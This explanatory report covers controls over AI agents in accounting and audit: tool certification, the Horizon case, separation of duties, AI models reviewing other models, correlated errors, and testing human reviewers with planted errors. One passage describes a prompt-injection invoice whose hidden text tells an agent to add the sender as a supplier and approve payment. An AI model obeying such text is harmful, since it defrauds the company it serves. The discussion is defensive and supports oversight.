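The FRC seems too generous in letting a team that runs a tool several times judge whether to document each run or only the final one. Suppose a tool flags a doubtful estimate in 70 percent of runs. A team that runs it three times has a 66 percent chance of getting at least one run with no flag (1 − 0.7³). If the team stops at that run and files only its result, a later inspector will see a clean result and no sign of the other runs. Recording the number of runs and any disagreement between them would take a minute.

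The same publication uses a hypothetical audit to show why it helps to keep the reason for each flag. A tool flags some journal entries as risky because their amounts are unusual for entries with that description at that time of day. The auditors find that the amounts are correct. They could stop there, but the reason for the flags suggests that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the odd ones. They examine those too and find that the descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine.

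### What the largest audit firms were monitoring

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) looked at how the six largest UK audit firms certify automated tools. Most had well-established processes for approving a tool before release, but they paid less attention to it afterward. The firms mostly monitored tools by counting how many teams used the more popular ones, typically for licensing purposes, and none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. Such a count would make a tool used on 300 audits look successful even if it had missed the same kind of error on all of them.

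Firms generally recertified a tool only after a change, and relied on the tool's owner to notice the change. Two firms made owners confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. One required recertification at least every three years, which is a sensible safeguard for stable software but a very long interval for a language model. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template, and some older tools had never gone through the formal process. The firms accepted that AI brought extra risks and were still planning how to address them.

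The FRC collected this evidence in 2024, so the firms may have improved since. *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, though inspectors saw only limited use on the audits they examined. The FRC plans to examine how the largest firms govern and monitor generative AI in another review. Until that review appears, there is little public evidence on whether anyone systematically checks these tools after release.

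### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-known failure to test what an accounting system did involved Horizon, a system without AI that the UK's state-owned Post Office introduced from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run many of the Post Office's branches. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If such a system records a £1,000 deposit twice, the branch appears to be £1,000 short, although nobody has taken anything. The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for such shortfalls and prosecuted many who could not explain them.

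Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette. The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, reports 736 prosecutions. The totals probably differ because some include only the cases the Post Office brought itself. The public inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened (The Independent, *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*).

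A group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and by the time the case ended in December 2019 they had proved that computer errors caused shortfalls it had blamed on them, according to Computer Weekly. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that 39 convictions were unsafe. In many of those cases the prosecution had shown a shortage on the Horizon computer system but no actual loss of money, and the Post Office had not obtained the detailed transaction data that Fujitsu held. The government later decided to overturn hundreds more.

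So the people with the strongest reason to test the figures could not get at records that could have helped them do so. In the first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that Post Office employees, including senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. In July 2026, Williams (2026) reported in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes, which cover the history of the system and the decisions around it, were still some months from completion.

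### The presumption that computers work properly

English law made Horizon's figures hard to contest. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defendant can show that the computer may not have been working correctly, the side relying on its evidence must prove that it was, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

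On paper this is a modest rule. The Justice Gap has also published the counterargument that admitting evidence is not the same as proving it accurate, and that defense lawyers could have challenged Horizon's figures and did not. But a defendant needs evidence of a fault before anyone has to prove that the system worked, and the company that runs the system usually holds that evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a speaker in the House of Lords saying in February 2026 that hidden flaws are very hard for a lone defendant to detect and that AI makes the presumption more dangerous.

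The presumption was still in place in March 2026 and does not seem to have been repealed since. In January 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on reforming it and named accounting programs such as Horizon as the kind of software a new rule should cover. It also noted that courts use computer evidence in huge numbers of cases, including driving offenses, so requiring proof every time could slow them badly. An amendment to the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* would have brought back section 69. According to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". In the March debate, as Parallel Parliament records, a member of the Lords still called the rule an "absurdity" and pressed the government to pursue the matter through the rules of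 court procedure.

Restoring section 69 would have helped the subpostmasters, but it is a poor fit for AI agents. A language model that records a delivery that never happened may be working as its developer built it, so proof that the computer was "operating properly" would establish very little. Probable Futures, an academic research project, told the ministry that both the old section and the presumption are outdated now that courts see the uncertain outputs of probabilistic models. It would be more useful to require evidence of how often the system gets this kind of entry wrong, along with the records behind the disputed entry.

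Companies can apply this to their own staff without waiting for Parliament. Suppose an agent reconciles the cash of 60 stores and reports that one is $9,000 short. Before accusing the store manager, the company should look for proof of the loss outside the agent's figures, such as a cash count and the bank's record of deposits. The manager should get the store's original transaction records, a list of every entry that the agent, head office or the vendor made in the store's accounts, the system's known faults, and help from someone who can read these records. The company can only provide this if it still has the records. Some subpostmasters cleared their names almost 20 years after their convictions, so a vendor that deletes its logs after 90 days may delete the only evidence that could clear the manager.

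## Independent checks: separation of duties and AI that reviews AI

A bank's deposit records can help clear a store manager of suspicion because the bank had no part in producing the company's figures. Companies try to build the same independence into their accounting by splitting tasks between people, and some now have a second AI model check the work of the first. Either arrangement works only if whatever caused the error doesn't also affect the checker.

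### A supplier that doesn't exist

An accounts clerk adds a supplier called Northgate Packaging to the company's records, using the clerk's brother's bank account. The clerk then enters a $9,400 invoice from Northgate, approves it and releases the payment. The ledger balances, the invoice looks like hundreds of others, and nobody else has had to review any of these steps.

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both cause an error or fraud and approve or conceal it. In a typical accounts department, one person adds suppliers, another approves invoices, a third releases payments and a fourth compares the bank statement with the ledger. A clerk who wanted to commit fraud would need an accomplice. Separation also catches honest mistakes, since the second person has no reason to defend the first one's work. It fails if people collude, or if the second person approves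 things without checking them.

Suppose the company lets one AI agent add suppliers, approve invoices and release payments to avoid waiting for a person at each step. The agent has no personal stake in the payments, but a fraudster no longer needs a job at the company to exploit these powers. An outsider could email an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to add the sender as a supplier and treat the invoice as approved. COSO lists this technique, known as prompt injection, among the risks of generative AI. Even without fraud, the agent could mistake a sales offer for an invoice, then create the supplier, approve the bill and pay it.

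Using several agents may not restore the separation of duties. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" agent that hands matching, research and supplier correspondence to specialized agents. It warns that such a workflow can merge separate roles into one process, and that one flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once. An agent may also build on another's wrong output because checking that output isn't part of its task. An administrator who can edit all the agents' instructions has every power the clerk had.

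### Separate identities and permissions

KPMG recommends giving agents only the access they need, and warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail. If three agents post under one account, nobody can easily tell which of them added Northgate. A company could divide the powers like this:

| | Add a supplier | Approve an invoice | Release a payment | Change agents' settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
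| Supplier agent | Propose | No | No | No |
| Matching agent | No | Up to $20,000 | No | No |
| Payment agent | No | No | Prepare | No |
| Accounts payable manager | Yes | Above $20,000 | No | No |
| Treasurer | No | No | Yes | No |
| Systems administrator | No | No | No | Propose; a second person approves |

The accounting system has to enforce these limits, not the agents' prompts.

COSO wants companies to prevent the people who configure AI from also approving or reviewing its output. Someone who could do both could adjust the AI until it produced the entry they wanted, then approve it. COSO also warns that software that routes work can create new conflicts, for instance by sending an invoice for approval to the person who ordered the goods. Companies should therefore simulate routing changes before using them.

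A company with three people in finance can't fill every row. Its owner could instead approve each new supplier and read the bank statement personally, which would address most of the Northgate fraud.

### When the finance chief changes the prompt

Management override is executives' use of their authority to bypass controls that work on everybody else. Separation of duties offers little protection against it, because the people with separate duties often report to the same executive. In 2001 and early 2002, executives at the telecommunications company WorldCom had staff record billions of dollars of network costs as assets, which let the company report profits instead of losses. Some of the accountants objected but made the entries anyway. The company's internal auditors eventually found the entries.

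An executive can change how an AI agent classifies spending by having its instructions rewritten, without persuading a clerk to make entries against their own judgment. Suppose a company spends $6 million a year on machine overhauls, and its agent has instructions to treat them as repairs unless the work order shows an improvement. The finance chief has someone reverse the instruction, so that overhauls count as improvements unless the work order shows only a repair. If this moves $2 million of ambiguous work from expenses to assets with a ten-year life, the year's pre-tax profit rises by about $1.8 million. Few of the entries look false on their own.

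A posting threshold can serve the same purpose. Lowering it from 95 to 85 percent for the last week of a quarter would let the agent post entries that the controller might have questioned. The finance chief could say the change was meant to speed up the close, and that might be true.

COSO tells companies to consider fraud through malicious configuration changes and to lock the settings. Requiring several people to approve a change won't stop an override if they all work for the finance chief. At least one approver should report to someone else, such as the general counsel, and the audit committee should see every change made near the end of a quarter.

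Agents allow a test that was impossible with WorldCom's accountants, whose work nobody could have repeated without the pressure from above. The company can run the quarter's overhaul invoices through both sets of instructions on a copy of the ledger and compare the profits. Allowing for some variation between runs, the audit committee would see that one edited sentence added $1.8 million to profit.

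### The case for a second model

A second model can read all 20,000 of the month's entries, which would take people about 1,000 hours. It can also check things that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as whether the wording of a work order fits the account the agent chose. COSO lists "multi-model validation" among its control methods, which means comparing outputs across independent models or against a fixed algorithm. It also says that AI can do validation work that would otherwise be impractical at scale.

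The FRC also lists review by another language model as a safeguard. It considers even the model that produced the output capable of reviewing it meaningfully if the prompt gives it different priorities for the review. The criticism can lead to a new draft, a rejection or a referral to a person. Gaetano (2026) reports in *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs* that the firm has gone further by selling external quality assessments (outside reviews of internal audit departments) performed by a team made up mainly of AI agents.

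There is good evidence that a second model can help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They calculated how much more accurate a model's answers would become if it kept trying until a checker accepted one. The gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks. That is encouraging for reconciliations, but it is weaker evidence that a checker can judge whether an overhaul is an improvement.

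### Four errors or twelve

Suppose a month's entries contain 100 errors and each of two AI checkers misses 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second misses 20 percent of the 20 errors the first missed, so four remain. If the second misses 60 percent of those 20, twelve remain.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

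missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ and p₂ both at 20 percent, this comes to 4 percent plus 16 percent times ρ.

| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Errors that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 (identical) | 20 |

A second checker's accuracy can matter more than how much it differs from the first. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, a second checker that misses 10 errors instead of 20 reduces the number missed by both from 12 to 8. Keeping the same accuracy but lowering the correlation to 0.4 reduces it only to about 10.

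The 20 percent figure may be optimistic. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent has to find the errors that model tends to make.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Measured correlations between language models' errors mostly fall between about 0.25 and 0.55. In the example, that would leave 8 to 13 errors, two or three times as many as independent checkers would leave.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. (The 60 percent in the example is a different measure, of how often the second checker fails when the first has failed.) More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On questions about Colombian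 law, models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). In accounting, if two models chose the same wrong account, their agreement would look like confirmation.

Adding more models helps surprisingly little. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

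effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong at once. Human annotators also shared errors, but less, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the 15 was right on nearly every question.

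Buying the second model from another developer lowers the correlation somewhat. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions. Gorbett and colleagues estimated 15 models' judgments from their internal signals and found that the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the signals. Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from mixing families, especially compared with self-checking. A company should therefore avoid letting a model check itself, but shouldn't expect a model from another developer to eliminate shared errors.

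Some errors seem impossible for any combination of models to catch. Chen gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent). That is more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models, though 17 is a small number to draw conclusions from.

A second model may be an even weaker check on estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by about 23 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by only about 6 percent at 0.77. If errors in estimated loss rates are as correlated as those forecasting errors, a second model that also proposes a 40 percent loss rate for the oldest debts adds very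 little support for that figure.

None of these studies used ledger entries, and newer models have replaced many of the ones they tested. The newer models may still share errors if more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. A company can measure how often its own two checkers miss the same errors by running both on past entries whose errors it already knows.

It can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a statement and its opposite separately. If a $48,000 overhaul must be either a repair or an improvement, a model that answers yes to both is wrong about one of them, and if both models answer yes to both, they share an error. But this test misses any case in which both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

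### Checks that don't share a model's weaknesses

Older accounting checks compare records or apply fixed limits, so they don't repeat a language model's misreadings. The FRC recommends fixed rules as a complement to language models, such as requiring that a figure fall within a plausible range or that the numbers in an output agree with each other. Each check has its own blind spots:

| Check | What it catches | What it cannot catch |
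|---|---|---|
| Balancing totals | One-sided entries; a batch of 500 invoices that produced only 498 entries | The wrong account or month; an invoice that reached the company twice |
| Matching order, receipt and invoice | Wrong prices and quantities; bills for goods that never arrived | A false order and receipt from colluding staff; many services, which leave no delivery record |
| Bank confirmation, in which the auditor asks the bank for the balance | Cash that doesn't exist | Whether the company owed what it paid; accounts at banks nobody asked |
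| Hard limit on posting | Any single entry above $20,000 | Small errors, and large amounts split into small ones |

Matching an invoice to a receipt is only as independent a check as the data it relies on. KPMG describes an agent that does the matching itself from documents in several formats. If that agent misreads 1,000 boxes as 1,200 on the warehouse's receipt, an invoice for 1,200 will match. A fixed program that compares the invoice with a count the warehouse typed into its own system would catch the difference.

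Bank confirmations are reliable because the bank has no stake in the company's figures, so the auditor has to be sure that the bank really sent the reply. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after two Philippine banks disowned documents that supposedly proved it had €1.9 billion in cash.

Some errors pass all four checks, including the 3,000 pallet deposits that the agent recorded as packaging costs. The entries balance, the documents match, the bank records agree and every amount is below the limit. A daily cap on the total the agent may post would slow the build-up of such errors, but discovering that the deposits are refundable requires reading the supplier's contract. A second model can do that, so it is still worth having despite the correlation between the two models' errors.

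Missing entries are also hard to catch, since there may be no document to match. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, an AI process used past invoice patterns to record expected costs. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the process stopped recording the monthly cost. The team noticed only when it compared the month's expenses with what it had expected. That comparison uses no AI, but it catches only gaps large enough to stand out.

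### The same model on both sides of the audit

Suppose the auditor's tool runs on the same model as the agent that applied a 0.5 percent loss rate to the new installment plans, when 6 percent would have been reasonable. The tool reads the same list of debts, notes that none is late and finds the rate consistent with past losses. The two firms are legally independent, but their analyses are wrong for the same reason.

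When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer. An audit firm that relies on its own AI tool should therefore ask which model the client used. If thousands of companies and their auditors depend on a few models, the same misreading could also go undetected in many audits in the same year.

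Two checks can share evidence as well as a model. If the auditor's tool also receives other lenders' loss rates on installment plans, it may well flag the 0.5 percent even though it is the same model, while a rival developer's model that receives only the company's list of debts may not. For a large estimate, the auditor gets more from outside evidence, such as what customers have since paid, than from switching models.

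*AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, lists three conditions for a trustworthy audit: the auditor is independent, has full access to the records and applies a standard set by someone else. It argues that AI developers fail all three because they define reliability, train for it, test for it and report the results. A model's assurance that it is reliable deserves no more weight than a manager's assurance that the accounts are right. Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, cites recent failures by large firms to control AI fabrications.

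The argument is strong against self-certification but less convincing against using AI to check entries. An auditor can find out whether a model catches duplicate invoices by testing it on invoices with known answers, without needing a general certificate for the model. Outsiders also test models regularly, as the academic studies of shared errors show, though without full access or an agreed standard. Human auditors aren't fully independent of one another either, since they learn from the same textbooks and often train at the same few firms.

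A reviewing model's approval is weak evidence if the reviewer shares the agent's underlying model, inputs or administrator. Disagreement between the two is still useful, because at least one must be wrong and a person can find out which. In the example with 12 shared misses, the second checker catches 8 of the 20 errors that the first missed. The other 12 look exactly like correct entries that both models accepted, so the company also has to sample entries on which the models agree.

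## Deciding where a human is needed, and testing whether oversight works

Sampling the entries on which two models agree takes time that the same few people also need for the review queue, the debt estimate and the agents' settings. Somebody has to decide where a person would help most, and then test whether having a person there helps.

Proportionality means matching human involvement to four things: the size of the misstatement a task could cause, the judgment it requires, whether the company can reverse a mistake, and how likely other checks are to catch the mistake in time. A rough calculation combines most of these:

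misstatement removed per hour = (chance of an error × its size × chance that other checks miss it × chance that the reviewer catches it) ÷ hours of review

If the agent's 20,000 entries a month total $60 million, the average entry is $3,000. The other figures below are assumptions.

| What the reviewer examines | Chance of an error | Size | Other checks miss it | Reviewer catches it | Hours | Removed per hour |
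|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An entry above the confidence threshold | 0.2% | $3,000 | 50% | 70% | 0.05 | $42 |
| An entry in the review queue | 6% | $3,000 | 50% | 70% | 0.05 | $1,260 |
| The estimate of unpaid debts | 20% | $100,000 | 90% | 50% | 2 | $4,500 |

Even if the $42 were ten times too low, entries above the threshold would still be the worst use of a reviewer's time. But the calculation uses averages, so it doesn't account for a single mistake that the agent repeats on 3,000 invoices. It also doesn't account for fraud. Someone who learns that nobody reads invoices under $5,000 could send a fake one for $4,900, so the company needs to review at least a small random sample from every class of entry.

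### Four tasks in one accounts department

| Task | Possible misstatement | Judgment | Can the company reverse it? | Other checks | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | Small per entry, large if repeated | Little | Yes, until payment | Strong | Review the queue and a random sample |
| Routine accruals | Moderate | Some | Usually corrects itself when the bill arrives | Fair | Review new, missing and unusual accruals |
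| Estimate of unpaid debts | Large | A great deal | Until publication | Weak | Form an independent view, then approve |
| Change to the posting threshold | Depends on how many entries it affects | A great deal | The setting, yes; its effects, only entry by entry | Weak | Two people approve before it takes effect |

If the agent accrues $40,000 for February's electricity and the bill in March is for $46,000, the accounting team sees the difference and corrects it before the company publishes anything. The same mistake in December may end up in the annual accounts. A company can therefore review accruals lightly in most months and more closely at the end of a quarter or year, without changing the agent.

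The threshold is the hardest of the four to rank, because changing it doesn't misstate anything by itself. Suppose the company lowers it from 95 to 85 percent, and 600 of the 1,000 entries in the monthly queue now post automatically. If those 600 contain 25 errors and the reviewer used to catch 70 percent of them, 17 or 18 more errors stay in the ledger every month. Such changes happen only a few times a year, so spending an hour reviewing each one adds little work.

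### What a bank regulator tells its examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, uses similar factors. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework, issued on November 4, 2026, to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The system's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

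According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework covers both a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, and a human on the loop, who monitors and can intervene. The choice between them may depend on the consequences, how autonomous the system is, whether its actions can be reversed and how much work there is. Invoice matching would mostly suit a human on the loop, and the debt estimate a human in the loop.

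The framework also gives an example of how to sort uses of AI into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the possible consequences, how much power the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight. Including oversight is reasonable for an examiner who wants to know how much risk remains. But when a company uses the tier to decide how much oversight to have, the reasoning can become circular. The agent gets a low rating because the controller reviews its work, and the low rating then justifies cutting the review. To avoid this, a company should first rate each task as if nobody were checking the work.

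The framework does not mention a bank's own financial reporting. The OCC lists credit decisions, payments, fraud detection, customer service, operations, risk management and market activities, but says the list is not complete, so an examiner could apply the framework to an agent that posts to the bank's ledger. The framework would add no new duty. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC has no authority over a packaging manufacturer.

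### What finance executives wrote for themselves

Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance executives, addresses financial reporting directly. In June, FEI (2026) released a framework on AI and internal control that a committee of controllers and chief accounting officers from large companies had developed with input from academics. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, which also advertises the framework for $195, describes four approaches that a company can use alone or together:

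- a human in the loop;
- performance testing;
- validation by several models;
- monitoring through data analytics.

Only the first has a person review individual outputs. Deloitte advises moving toward continuous monitoring and favoring automated controls over manual ones. FEI's committee chose to test outcomes because companies often can't inspect how an AI system reaches its results.

Testing outcomes works well for invoice matching, where the company can establish the right answer within minutes, but less well for the debt estimate, where the right answer may not be known for a year. The four approaches also can't replace one another. A company that relied only on several models would be exposed to the errors those models share, and one that relied only on analytics would learn about a wrong payment after the money had left.

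### Letting an agent earn its freedom

Under graduated autonomy, people relax their approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, made a related proposal in June 2024. He pointed out that electronic trading systems first gave traders information, then worked alongside them, and finally executed trades as agents. He urged banks to put controls between the equivalent stages of AI adoption (ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024)). The SEC chief accountant's December 2026 advice follows the same logic.

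In an accounts department, the agent might begin by proposing matches for a clerk to post. After 299 randomly chosen matches without an error, it could post invoices under $1,000 by itself, and after another clean sample, invoices under $20,000. The company should decide in advance when it would withdraw this permission, such as after a model update, a new invoice format or an error rate above a set limit. A good record in matching invoices should not qualify the agent to estimate debts.

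This method's weakness is that an agent's record includes only the errors somebody found. If 60 of the 1,000 entries in the queue are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 42, the agent appears to have an error rate of 4.2 percent. If a careless reviewer catches only six, the rate appears to be 0.6 percent. A company with the careless reviewer would therefore relax its approvals sooner. Its staff would then see fewer entries and have even less chance of noticing that they had underestimated the error rate.

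### Green's case against requiring a human

Putting a person in the right place helps only if the person can do the job. The policy scholar Ben Green doubts this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green's subject is government agencies, but the argument carries over to companies:

1. A policy lets an organization use a fallible system on condition that a person oversees it.
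2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can correct the system's errors, biases and inflexibility.
3. The vast majority of research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The organization feels protected anyway, so it adopts systems that it might otherwise have rejected or tested harder.
5. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the policymakers face less accountability because a human was supposed to prevent it.

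If all five are true, a mandate can do more harm than good by making a poor system look legitimate and leaving the overseer with the blame. Green would instead require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to show evidence that their proposed oversight works and to submit that evidence for public approval.

Mitchell and colleagues think that agents make the overseer's job even harder. A person who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions, judge its accuracy and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces plans and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Official frameworks list the abilities overseers must have, but contain little on whether overseers can realistically use them at each decision.

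Even so, Mitchell and colleagues consider human oversight essential because nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do. They propose supporting the overseer with deliberate pauses at important moments, training in the signs of fatigue, rotation between tasks, and work that maintains skills. This partly answers Green, since people who fail under bad conditions might do better under good ones. Experienced users may also adapt on their own. Anthropic's data on its own agents suggest that these users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often.

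A second reply is that unreliable oversight can still be worth having. A reviewer who catches 42 of 60 errors doesn't guarantee accurate accounts, but the company is better off with that reviewer if nothing else would catch the 42. Accountants also have an advantage over many of the officials Green writes about. A clerk who doubts an invoice can look up the warehouse's count, while a social worker who doubts a risk score has no document that shows what a family will do next year. Accountants lose this advantage when they review the debt estimate, because they are also predicting what people will do.

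US public companies already have to do part of what Green asks for, because a review that nobody has evaluated shouldn't count for much in management's yearly assessment of controls. It is also hard to say how many companies adopt worse systems because they expect a person to catch the errors. Most buy agents to save money and might buy the same ones without that expectation.

Green's argument is convincing against a rule that only requires a human to be present, but it largely doesn't apply to a rule that requires evidence of what that person catches. The OCC, for example, discloses that AI helped prepare its framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, but a reader can't tell how many mistakes the human found.

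### Accepting more errors to reduce the total risk

The FRC argues that auditors may accept a tool with a higher risk of faulty output if the expected audit risk is still lower than with the alternatives. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement.

If one of a company's 2,000 contracts contains a lease large enough to make the accounts materially wrong, an auditor who reads 200 at random, without a single mistake, has a 10 percent chance of finding it. A tool that reads all 2,000 but misses 15 percent of leases has an 85 percent chance, so it is the better choice even though the auditor makes no mistakes. A real auditor would narrow the gap by reading the largest contracts first.

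The conclusion depends on the 15 percent. If the tool misses every lease with unusual wording, and this lease is one of them, the tool will not find it. The FRC also cautions that a procedure covering every item may give weaker evidence about each one than traditional audit work does, so the auditor shouldn't treat the tool's 2,000 quick readings as thorough.

The same reasoning supports less human review in some cases. The FRC says review may be less extensive if a tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it, and may need to be more so if staff write their own prompts. It also suggests stricter rules on a tool's use where reviewers may not reliably spot its errors. To apply that advice, a firm has to know how well its reviewers spot errors, but the tests the FRC describes measure only the tool.

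### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A company can measure its reviewers by putting known errors in front of them and counting how many they catch. Airports test security screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. No finance department seems to have published such a test of people who review an agent's entries, so the numbers below are invented.

To test the reviewers, internal audit takes 1,000 old entries whose correct treatment it has established, puts errors in 50 of them, and loads all 1,000 into a copy of the approval system. It should not plant errors in the real ledger, where a forgotten error would make the books wrong and might lead to a payment. The errors should resemble those the agent makes and appear about as often, since reviewers probably miss a larger share of rare errors. The reviewers may know that the company runs tests, but not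 which entries belong to one.

For each entry, internal audit records whether the reviewer caught the error, whether they raised a false alarm, whether they overrode the agent, and how long they took. It then runs the same entries through the company's other checks, such as fixed rules and reconciliations, without a reviewer, because those checks would have caught some of the errors anyway.

| Type of error | Planted | Reviewers caught | Other checks caught | Only reviewers caught | Nobody caught |
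|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 15 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate invoice | 15 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong account | 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 35 | 26 | 11 | 13 |

The reviewers caught 35 of the 50 planted errors (70 percent), but other checks would have caught 24 of those 35. Review therefore added 11 catches, or 22 percent of the planted errors. The earlier estimate that an hour of review removes $1,260 of misstatement holds only if reviewers catch the errors that other checks miss as often as they catch the rest. In this test they caught them less often, which lowers the estimate to about $790 an hour.

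The reviewers also questioned 29 of the 950 correct entries and wrongly changed three of them. Overall, the review reduced the number of wrong entries from 24 to 16, made up of 13 that nobody caught and the three that the reviewers created. It took 50 hours, or just over six hours for each wrong entry in the net reduction.

Override counts are easy to misread without planted errors. The reviewers overrode the agent 38 times, and because the company knew the correct answers, it could tell that 35 of those overrides were right. In daily work, overrides could rise because the agent has become worse, because the reviewers have become more careful, or because they have started to reject good entries.

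### How far to trust the result

With only 50 planted errors, chance affects the results a good deal. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 81 percent for the reviewers' catch rate, and from about 13 to 35 percent for the share of errors that review added. Both intervals assume that catches are independent, so they are too narrow if one tired person handled most of the entries or if a single gap in knowledge explains most of the misses.

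Small improvements are hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 70 to 80 percent, a company would need about 290 planted errors for each version of the process. With 50 planted errors per 1,000 entries and three minutes to review each entry, each version would take 290 hours of review. Most companies should test only changes that they expect to make a large difference, or combine the results of small monthly tests over a year or two.

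Large judgments are harder to test this way because there are few of them. Internal audit could plant one flaw a month in an old debt estimate, such as a wrong payment date or a missing note that the largest customer has lost its main contract. If the controller caught 9 of 12 in a year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 91 percent. The company would learn more from the individual misses than from the percentage. It could also compare past estimates with what customers later paid.

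Staff need to know how the company will use the results. If missed errors count against them but false alarms don't, it makes sense for them to question everything, which would catch more errors but make the close much slower.

### Adding, moving or removing a check

The company should decide before the test what result would change its mind, because afterward almost any number can seem good enough.

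The results of the invented test support reassigning the reviewers. They spend much of their time on quantities and duplicates, which the other checks nearly always catch, and they miss most of the wrong accounts, which nothing else catches. The company could let fixed rules check quantities and duplicates, and give the reviewers the work orders and contracts they need to judge the accounts. It would lose at most three catches in 50. If the reviewers then caught 14 of 20 wrong accounts instead of 8, the company would catch more errors overall, though an improvement of that size in such a small test could still be partly luck.

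A new check makes sense where the errors that existing checks miss could add up to a material misstatement. To estimate how many are missed, the company can plant errors among the entries that the agent posts without review. Suppose the other checks catch only 8 of 40 planted errors, and the agent makes 40 such real errors a month, averaging $3,000. About $96,000 of errors would then get through each month. Even if every error went in the same direction, the total would be less than $1.2 million a year, below the $2.5 million the company treats as material. A daily human check would be hard to justify on these numbers, but a short review of 20 random entries after every model update is still worthwhile, because an update can introduce one mistake that affects thousands of invoices.

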